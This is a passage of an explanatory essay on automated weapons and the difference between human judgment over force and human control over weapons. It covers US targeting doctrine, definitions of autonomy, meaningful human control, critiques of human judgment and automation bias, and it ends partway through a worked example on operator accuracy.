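# Human judgment and human control in weapons: when automation improves decisions over the use of force

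## Weapons with automated functions and the decisions people make about them

Armed forces have automated parts of an attack for decades. Radar systems detect aircraft and missiles, computers rank them by threat, and some guns and interceptors can then fire without anyone approving each shot. In the past ten years, machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, has extended automation to the earlier work of searching drone video for targets and proposing which to strike. People still make decisions throughout, but the substance of those decisions varies greatly between systems.

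Human judgment over the use of force is a person's informed decision about whether, when, where and against what to use force. Human control over the weapon is a person's ability to direct, stop or change what the weapon does. An attack can involve much of one and little of the other, and governments disagree over which of them the rules should require.

### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Department of Defense, 2018). "Fix" means confirming what and where an object is, and "target" covers the decision to attack. Suppose the target is a truck carrying a ballistic missile, hidden in ordinary traffic.

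The first sign of a truck may come from a drone's camera or from a receiver that picks up radar signals. Software can search hours of video and flag a vehicle of the right shape. A person then decides whether to pursue the detection. The staff can treat it as a possible target, pass it to a slower planning process, keep looking, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list, which records what the force must not attack.

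Next, more sensors turn towards the truck. Software can compare its outline and radio emissions with stored examples and calculate its coordinates. Someone has to decide whether the match is good enough to count as a positive identification, and estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, which sets the time available for later steps. Tracking software can then follow the truck through turns and from one camera to another, while people decide which sensors they can spare for it. If the software loses the truck, for example under a bridge, the crew usually has to repeat the identification, because the next truck to come out may be a different one.

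The fourth step includes most of the formal decisions. Staff check that the truck fits the commander's objectives and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) allow the attack. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Software can do much of this work, including pairing weapons with targets, modeling the blast and ranking the options. An authorized officer then approves or refuses the strike. Where a strike might kill civilians, the Department of Defense ruled out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and it referred cases above a set level of expected damage to the secretary of defense or the president.

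During the strike, a machine can time the release and steer the weapon. People transmit the order and keep checking the scene for changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the target. Software can then compare images from before and after the strike, and a person decides whether it worked and whether to repeat it.

In the manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing are mainly work for sensors, while targeting and engaging involve many decisions. Automating the sensor work still affects human judgment, because those decisions depend on its results. The officer who approves the strike in step four relies on the identification from step two, and if the software has mistaken a water tanker for a missile launcher, even a careful officer can approve the wrong strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may also complete the first five steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

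People also make many of the decisions well before the truck appears. Commanders set priorities, name the most important kinds of target and state how much risk to civilians they will accept. If planners have studied a target in advance, people mostly use the last steps to confirm or cancel what was decided days earlier.

Some of the 2018 wording is now out of date. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but has not published it. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the older rules have a person start each action, while under the new text AI would start some steps under a person's supervision. The US Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May with 50 revised definitions from the joint text, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

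### Three kinds of weapon and one kind of software

The most widely used definitions come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who or what selects the target, where selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Department's example is the "fire and forget" homing missile, which guides itself to a target the crew has chosen. A semi-autonomous system may also detect and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator selects the targets.

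A missile that locks on after launch carries no fixed picture of one tank, so the crew selects its target indirectly. They choose a time and place to fire so that the seeker will probably find only the tank they chose when it switches on. Whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. The same missile would fall outside the category if the crew sent it to search for any tank of a certain model, because the Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a selected group, but not a type of tank.

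An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a long-standing example. It circles over an area until it detects a transmitting radar, then dives into it. People choose the area and the kind of radar, but nobody picks out the individual radar that the Harpy destroys. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the US Department of Defense dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 definition of autonomous weapon systems. The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem to.

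Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, but whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, can work this way. ARI, an American policy group, lists it with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-class munitions as weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The group calls autonomy in weapons "a half-century-old reality". It worries that engineers, who could trace why older systems with rule-based software fired, often cannot do so for newer systems whose software learned from data.

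The Department wrote its definitions largely to prevent unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unlawful levels of collateral damage. Such harm can also begin with a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions, including targets, and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. According to ARI, the algorithm brings up targets and people decide what to do about them. An advocate of such tools quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* called the choice of target "fundamentally a decision that a human should make" and said that the software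 only gives a trained officer better data to make it with.

The directive covers only weapons, so a recommendation tool by itself falls outside its three categories. When such a tool is used with a weapon, software can propose a target, an operator can click to accept it, and a homing missile can then hit it. Under the Department's definitions, the operator has selected the target and the missile is semi-autonomous, regardless of how much the operator knew about the target when clicking.

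People use the terms even more loosely outside the directive. While an update of the directive was pending, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses a simpler vocabulary. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike unless that person acts, "on the loop" if the weapon can strike on its own while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon strikes without such supervision. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) matches the three phrases to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories.

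Nobody has settled what the loop contains. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and former AI ethics chief, who wrote that the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop". If the loop begins when a Harpy leaves its launcher, no person is in it. If it begins with the mission, the loop for the same weapon contains the analysts who studied the enemy's radars, the commander who approved the attack, and the crew who set the search area and the hour of launch.

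Deveraux concludes that a human is always in the loop, because people design these weapons, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. This is too broad to be a useful test, since it would put a person in the loop of a landmine that kills someone ten years after the war, and would not distinguish any weapon from any other. He is more convincing on the narrower point that arguments about autonomy have concentrated on the last seconds before impact, while much of the judgment in an attack, if there is any, comes earlier.

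The same ambiguity can make a person's role look larger than it is. An officer who must press a button before each launch is in the loop for launching, but may have joined the choice of targets only at the end, after software had drawn up the list. According to Amoussou, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be true whether a person weighs every proposal or accepts them all.

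Even specialists use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* uses "human-on-the-loop" for decision-making in which commanders remain the "final arbiters of lethal force", which many writers would call "human-in-the-loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that some legal scholars use "the loop" to mean the algorithmic decision process itself. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which steps the loop covers and what the human does there.

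### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, applies to attacks with any type of weapon. It requires the attacker to make three judgments. States set out these requirements in 1977 in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the requirements also largely bind states outside that treaty as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A man with a rifle may look much the same on camera whether he is a soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender. To tell them apart, an observer may need to know who lives in the village, what happened there that morning and whether farmers in the region carry rifles. Buildings raise the same difficulty,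 since a school can become a military objective when troops occupy it and stop being one when they leave.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help assess the civilian harm by estimating how many people a given bomb would kill in a given building at a given hour. The military advantage depends on the battle plan. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the night before an enemy column crosses it and almost nothing the day after, even though the bridge looks the same. There is also no agreed unit for weighing lives against military advantage. The Department of Defense therefore treats the damage estimate as information for the commander who applies the rule.

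The rule on precautions in attack obliges commanders to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the alternatives. An officer who knows that a factory's workers go home at six can wait until seven. Nobody could learn the workers' hours from a single image of a full car park at three in the afternoon. The duty to cancel continues after the attack is approved, so somebody must still be able to notice a change and act on it.

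All three judgments draw on what researchers call situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Sensors supply only part of it. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, observes that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis, and that lawyers rarely discuss such analysis until an attack has caused unanticipated civilian harm. Examining imagery more closely does not help much when the record of what a building is used for is out of date. Fecteau, an information operations officer who works with AI, wrote that people had checked satellite imagery before the 2026 strike on a school in Iran, but that outdated intelligence had probably missed the school.

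States argue over all these terms at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017. Deveraux noted in January 2026 that the international community has struggled to agree even on a definition of these weapons.

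A definition would settle which weapons a rule covers, but not what a person must contribute for a decision to use force to be theirs. It would still be unclear whether the decision belongs to an operator who selects each target knowing only its label on a screen, or to a commander who studies a target for a week and leaves the final hour to a machine.

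## Judgment over the use of force and control over the weapon

In August 2018, the American delegation to the UN group of experts distinguished human judgment over the use of force from human control over the weapon in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). An operator could control every aspect of a weapon, the delegation wrote, and still exercise little or no judgment by reflexively pressing a button whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Automation can also support judgment, because an operator freed from basic tasks may have more time to understand the broader situation and may decide better.

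The delegation offered no evidence that operators use the saved time to make better decisions. Its next example was a system that takes the controls of an aircraft about to hit the ground. Such a system does what any pilot would want, which is different from choosing whom to attack.

The delegation also said its main concern was ensuring that weapons carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That is a narrower aim than protecting judgment. An officer who accepts a proposed target after two seconds intends the strike, and a reliable missile will carry out that intention exactly, but the officer has not exercised judgment if judgment means making an informed decision.

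### Four combinations of control and judgment

A person can have judgment over the use of force, control over the weapon, both, or neither. The scenes in the table are hypothetical, but the Reaper drone, the Maven software and the SMArt 155 artillery shell are real.

| Combination | Weapon and operator | Control over the weapon | Judgment over the use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with judgment | A Reaper crew with a laser-guided Hellfire missile has watched a building for two days | The crew can hold fire, or move the laser in flight and steer the missile into empty ground | The crew knows who comes and goes, and waits until the family next door has left |
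| Control without judgment | An officer approves targets that Maven proposes, and a drone crew strikes them | The officer can refuse any target and call off any strike | The officer sees a label and a map position, and accepts every proposal |
| Judgment without continuous control | An artillery commander fires SMArt 155 shells, which search for armored vehicles as they come down | Nobody can recall or redirect the shells | The commander has confirmed a tank column in open country, checked for civilian traffic and chosen the time and area |
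| Neither | A unit launches a loitering munition that has image-recognition software and no radio link | Nobody can stop it after launch | The commander wrongly believes that the software can tell tanks from tractors, and sends it over farmland |

Something close to the second row may already occur. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that people working with Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Analysts may have studied some of those targets for days beforehand, and approving a target is a separate act from ordering a strike, so the pace alone does not prove that nobody thought about the targets. Still, 45 seconds is rarely enough to find a mistake in a file somebody else put together, so if there was judgment, most of it came earlier and from other people.

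The artillery commander's judgment depends on facts that can change before the weapon strikes. A shell lands within a minute or two, so little is likely to change on the way. A munition that circles for six hours may still be searching for targets after the tanks have left and a convoy of refugees has arrived. The United States accepts that an attack on an authorized target may be "unintended" if the situation has changed since the authorization, for instance because the two sides have agreed on a ceasefire. Its directive therefore required weapons to finish their attacks within the time the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator.

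### How "meaningful human control" acquired its content

The American diplomats were arguing against a phrase that had become a major theme of the UN talks in 2014. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the British disarmament group Article 36. A government minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note about a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire without asking anyone would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

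Both statements can be true if setting up the mission counts as control. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so control in this sense would rule nothing out. It added the word "meaningful" and spelled out some minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
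- **Action.** A person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The group applied these requirements to each individual attack. An attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Two years later, in a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

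The phrase soon spread, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were leaving out its ending, "over individual attacks". Without those words, it was unclear whether a human should control the weapon, some of its functions, or the attack.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a much stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that hardly any weapon in history would meet this standard. Soldiers have lacked a full view of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can stop a rock once it is thrown. They argued that a standard that rules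 out even the sling does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, started from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. All the pilot's information about the target comes from sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. At least 30 countries have operator-supervised defenses like Phalanx. People control these by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them so they can switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre regard human control as meaningful in all these cases.

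In an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. Like a pilot firing a missile, this person acts on a signal from a machine and has little time. But the pilot also knows something about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and can conclude from this that the shot would be wrong, whereas the person in the room has no grounds for refusing to fire.

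From these cases Horowitz and Scharre drew three requirements. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. And the weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training must give them effective control over its use. No single person has to know everything. A pilot who bombs a fixed target can rely on the lawyers and planners who studied it, and each of them answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly, though a pilot in the air may have no practical way to check their work.

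*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for diplomats, gives the fullest account of what meaningful human control requires. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, had coined the phrase, and he wrote the briefing with the political scientist Heather Roff. It starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

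Roff and Moyes then named four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and where it will operate. A person must act while that information is still current, and someone or something must be able to intervene in time. Finally, people must be accountable to a certain standard. These elements apply over the whole life of a weapon, from its design to the investigation after a strike.

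They did not, however, accept good design or high-level approval as a substitute for judgment during the fighting. They argued that a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks in it, and that someone at the tactical level, where units fight, has to apply legal judgment to each attack. They worried that "attack" could be defined too broadly. If a state may describe a week of autonomous hunting across a province as one attack, a single decision will formally satisfy the law, even though the person who made it knew almost nothing about the individual strikes. They conceded that nobody has settled how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

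### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to give these lists a theoretical basis. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action only if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who sees an injured stranger in the street but cannot go out to help because of a severe phobia of open spaces fails the first condition, since the process does not respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether the whole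 process, including the weapon, meets both conditions.

Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To define this they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if the facts were different. Let *P* stand for "there are children at the target". A system tracks *P* if two statements hold:

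- if *P* were true, the system would report that there are children;
- if *P* were false, the system would not report that there are children.

A single correct report is not enough, because the system may have been right by luck. Image-recognition software once learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and did it well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting model with the same flaw could pass its trials and then fail on a battlefield with different weather.

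To meet the condition, the system must report the facts and also change what it does when they give the people behind it a reason to change their plans. If the commander would not strike with children present, the system must stop the strike when children are there. The philosophers accept that no system will be right every time, so someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

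The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person does not have to be the operator at the moment of the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when the car hits someone, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

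One of their cases shows how tracing can fail even when nobody has bad intentions. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well, but assume that commanders will take responsibility for when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they were poorly trained and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The commander over the farmland in the table's last row is in this position. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

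On this theory, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, both conditions hold, and the attack is a deliberate crime. The theory also allows the human decision to come well before the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took seriously the legal scholar Mark Roorda's proposal that NATO's ordinary targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under control without an operator at the moment of attack, but they doubted that commanders yet understood the weapons well enough. Before launching one, a general would have to consider its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, the chances of switching it off in time, its resistance to hacking, and its crew's training.

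The relevant reasons and understanding can belong to a designer or a legislator, so an officer who approves every target reflexively could apparently work within a system under meaningful human control, provided that the software tracks the right reasons and somebody else understands it and accepts responsibility. The officer would then be superfluous. Roff and Moyes would reject this arrangement because they require a person to apply legal judgment to each attack. The two accounts of meaningful human control can therefore conflict over who has to judge and when, which is the point that matters most here.

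### What the United States and its critics disagree about

The American paper describes an operator who might have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" but no judgment. By Roff and Moyes's second premise, that operator does not have meaningful control. Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre, and Roff and Moyes had all denied that pressing a button without thinking counts as meaningful control before the American paper was written, so its contrast between control and judgment seems to address a weak version of the rival view.

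Roff thinks there is little left to argue about. In 2016 she told delegates that "appropriate human judgment", the American term, could be reconciled with meaningful human control. She repeated this after a 2024 conference in Vienna in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for CERL, an American center on ethics and the rule of law. There she compared the dispute to two pronunciations of "tomato". In her account, meaningful human control always referred to the processes and rules by which people manage the use of force, not to direct control of the weapon.

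The objection succeeds against the American example, but some people did hold the view the delegation was arguing against. The phrase was being used without saying what humans should control, as UNIDIR had warned, and some scholars insisted on a human decision shortly before every attack. Roff criticizes such people too. She thinks it illogical, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon because a person fired the mortar. Not everyone thought "judgment" was the better word. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, called it "more passive" than control.

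The United States also argued that "control" draws attention to the wrong thing. Controls differ so much between weapons that lessons from one system may not apply to another. Existing treaties on the conduct of war aim to ensure distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is useful insofar as it helps with those. People remain responsible for their decisions to use force whether or not they steer the weapon by hand. Sensors and computers also often let militaries determine more precisely when, where and how they apply force.

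The argument about differing controls works only against manual control, which Roff says she never meant. The delegation made its argument about precision under a heading that autonomous functions can enhance "human control over the use of force". It therefore relied on the concept it wanted to set aside, in much the sense that Article 36 had given it. The argument from the treaties is stronger. The law protects civilians, and a rule that demanded more human involvement would be hard to defend if it led to more civilian deaths. But the same treaties place their duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", from which Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters expected people to use their judgment on each attack.

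The critics' best counter-charge is against the word "appropriate", which does not tell a commander whether an arrangement involves too little judgment. The delegation explained that the term is flexible and sets no fixed level of human judgment. It said that what is appropriate varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. It also opposed writing best practices into new international standards, because technology would soon make them obsolete.

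Elsewhere in the paper, the Americans did state one minimum, which is that commanders must make the legal judgments the law of war requires, including those on distinction and proportionality. The directive also required realistic testing, training and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. None of these requirements specifies how many strikes one judgment may cover, or how much time may pass between the judgment and the last strike.

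Proponents of human control also leave some of their terms undefined. Article 36 asks for "adequate" information. Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" predictability and intervention, but admit that it may be difficult to specify how much is sufficient. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that an undefined standard could end up as "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Roff wrote in 2024 that she had not seen much clarity result from all the work on the standard.

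Even without their weakest arguments, the two sides still disagree about weapons that search large areas for a long time. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy enemy radars. If it searches one valley for twenty minutes and the commander knows what is in the valley, both sides can accept it. If it searches a whole region for three days and attacks a series of targets, Roff and Moyes would require fresh judgments along the way. The American text leaves the matter to the commander and the reviewers who approved the weapon, and its requirements might well be met, because enemy radars emit signals that civilian objects generally do not. The two standards therefore differ more as the search covers more ground and lasts longer, and the more flexible American standard gives less protection when the original judgment is out of date.

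### Whether human judgment deserves the protection

Both standards assume that a person's judgment is worth having. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare real machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger.

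Heller takes up an example that critics often use, in which a soldier meets two boys who are pointing toy guns at him while their mother looks on in alarm. The critics say a human will see the fear in her face, understand that it is a game and lower his weapon. Heller supposes instead that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die, that there is fighting all around, and that the boys are fifteen. This soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or the game for a threat, and shoot. Heller argues that an ability people have in calm conditions is little evidence of what they will do in combat.

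He supports this with experiments. In one, American military cadets saw brief images of men holding guns or ordinary objects, and more often mistook tools for guns after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. In another, trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six realistic 18-minute simulations. They gave too much weight to evidence that confirmed their conclusions and ignored how common each kind of aircraft was. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. These results are good evidence that human judgment under pressure is poor, but they do not show that a machine would have done better on the same tasks.

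Heller thinks that meaningful human control makes matters worse. A person supervising a weapon has the soldier's weaknesses and may also trust the machine too much, trust it too little, or lose concentration while watching it. Faster weapons and swarms will put more strain on supervisors. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to complying with the law.

Heller's alternative is "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, people calmly choose a lawful target or class of targets, with time to reflect and consult others, and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. Despite his criticism of human judgment, Heller keeps it but moves it to an earlier stage, much as with the artillery commander in the table. This suits a fight between warships on the open sea, where the relevant facts change slowly. It works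 badly in a town, because people certifying a weapon on Monday can't know who will be sheltering in a school on Thursday, when the duty to cancel an excessive attack still applies.

Schwarz and Renic deny that critics need to assume an ideal human. They acknowledge that soldiers are often cruel and wrong, but argue that flawed people made the laws of war for flawed people. In their view, these laws presuppose someone who understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it, and a machine lacks this understanding however accurate it is. In 2013, Article 36 made a related argument that the rule of proportionality works only through people who weigh the matter, and that it has moral force because people who could break it keep choosing to comply.

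Heller's points about psychology do not weaken this argument, because it does not depend on people judging well. Taken strictly, though, the argument would forbid an autonomous weapon that killed half as many civilians as soldiers do. Its defenders would have to justify the deaths of civilians whom the weapon would have spared.

Schwarz and Renic also criticize Heller's evidence of how well machines perform. Heller cited a system that recognizes weapons with nearly 95% certainty, a figure they traced to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. The criticism is fair and shows that Heller judged human performance more strictly than vendors' claims, but it doesn't establish how well current military systems perform. Schwarz and Renic add that machines change the human role even when a person stays in the loop, citing the rapid approvals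 in Maven. Heller's comparison of soldiers with autonomous weapons doesn't cover that arrangement.

Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded the point about corporate claims and narrowed his position. He replied that the comparison is empirical and that its result will vary with the type of combat. Autonomous weapons may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in dense cities that may take decades or never happen. He argued that a state that wants to use such a weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that situation. He also said he would change his mind if machines never became that good, and complained that his critics would not say what would change theirs.

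CNAS (2018) asked which decisions in war need human judgment "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't". Schwarz and Renic argue both that machines cannot make such decisions and that they shouldn't, and Heller is right that they do not always keep the two arguments apart. Building better machines would answer only the first argument.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes an order he gave in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a battle, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he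 still argues that a person must make such decisions.

The episode supports Heller at least as well as it supports Ramos. The platoon had taken casualties and climbed some 3,000 feet, so its leader was deciding under the conditions Heller describes. Ramos exercised judgment in the sense used here, weighing several sources that agreed with one another but were wrong. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too. The episode does show tracing in practice, since there was never any doubt about who had decided and who would answer for it. Tracing is valuable, but it is a different benefit from accuracy, and it did not help the two wounded men.

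Ramos and Heller agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in other uncluttered places, and Heller expects them to succeed first in roughly the same places. They disagree about their use on city streets. Ramos holds that machines compute and do not judge, and that more data will not change this, while Heller treats that as an open question.

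Ramos also thinks the outcome in 2009 might have been different if software had compared the sensor feeds and warned the platoon leader of contradictions. He would still leave the decision to the platoon leader. The warning would have helped only if that officer, exhausted and under fire, had noticed it and believed it over his own snipers' reports.

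## How approval of machine recommendations becomes reflexive

People can make mistakes with software by dismissing a correct warning, as Ramos might have done in 2009, or by accepting a recommendation that a few minutes of checking would have shown to be wrong. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice that they should follow, and automation bias when they rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

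Reflexive approval, which is accepting a machine's recommendation without weighing it, often accompanies automation bias, but each can occur without the other. An officer may study a recommendation for an hour and still trust the software too much. Another may approve every output of a system that is almost never wrong, relying on it about as much as its accuracy warrants but exercising no judgment. Most experiments measure whether people reach the right answer, so they provide better evidence about bias than about judgment.

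### From checking to accepting

Suppose software sends an intelligence officer a map position labeled "missile launcher". To check the label, she has to open the drone video, compare the vehicle with reference pictures and ask other analysts whether a launcher unit is in the area. These checks take ten minutes, but the vehicle may leave within five.

In her first week she checks everything she can, and the software is right nine times out of ten. Her trust grows, as it should. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which people trusted an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one. But each check now seems less useful, and more recommendations are waiting. By the second month she opens the video only when a label looks odd, and eventually she stops opening it, without ever deciding to stop judging. A label that once prompted her to look is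 now enough to convince her that a launcher is there. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, quote an older description of this change by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who called automated output a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

In many laboratory studies, participants learn the true answer after each decision, but the officer may not. If a strike burns out a truck, pictures taken afterwards may look much the same whether it was a launcher or a water tanker. The good record she bases her trust on can therefore include errors that nobody noticed.

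She may also defer because it protects her. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people escape some of the guilt for a bad outcome by sharing responsibility with a machine or with the superiors who authorized it. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has nobody to share the responsibility with. Sometimes the cause is standing procedure rather than the operator's psychology. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and then the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them.

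### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Over-reliance leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on the water tanker. Such errors contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. If the software fails to flag a bus pulling up beside the target, a drone operator who relies on alerts may not notice it and cancel the strike.

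An approval step can catch mistakes in what the software recommends, but it does little about what the software omits. An officer can carefully review a hundred proposed targets and learn nothing about the launcher that the software missed. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) gives the similar example of a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The commander can refuse to strike it, but has little chance to consider alternatives that never appeared on the screen. Talbert argues that the software has narrowed the choice before anyone begins to weigh it.

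### What an operator adds to 100 recommendations

Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An operator who approves all of them makes 90 correct decisions. Another operator catches a share *d* of the wrong recommendations but also rejects a share *f* of the right ones. The number of correct decisions is then

90(1 − *f*) + 10*d* = 90 + 10*d* − 90*f*.

This is more than 90 only if *d* is more than nine times *f*. Right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, so doubting a small share of the right ones can cancel the benefit of doubting a much larger share of the wrong ones.

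| Operator | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 74 |
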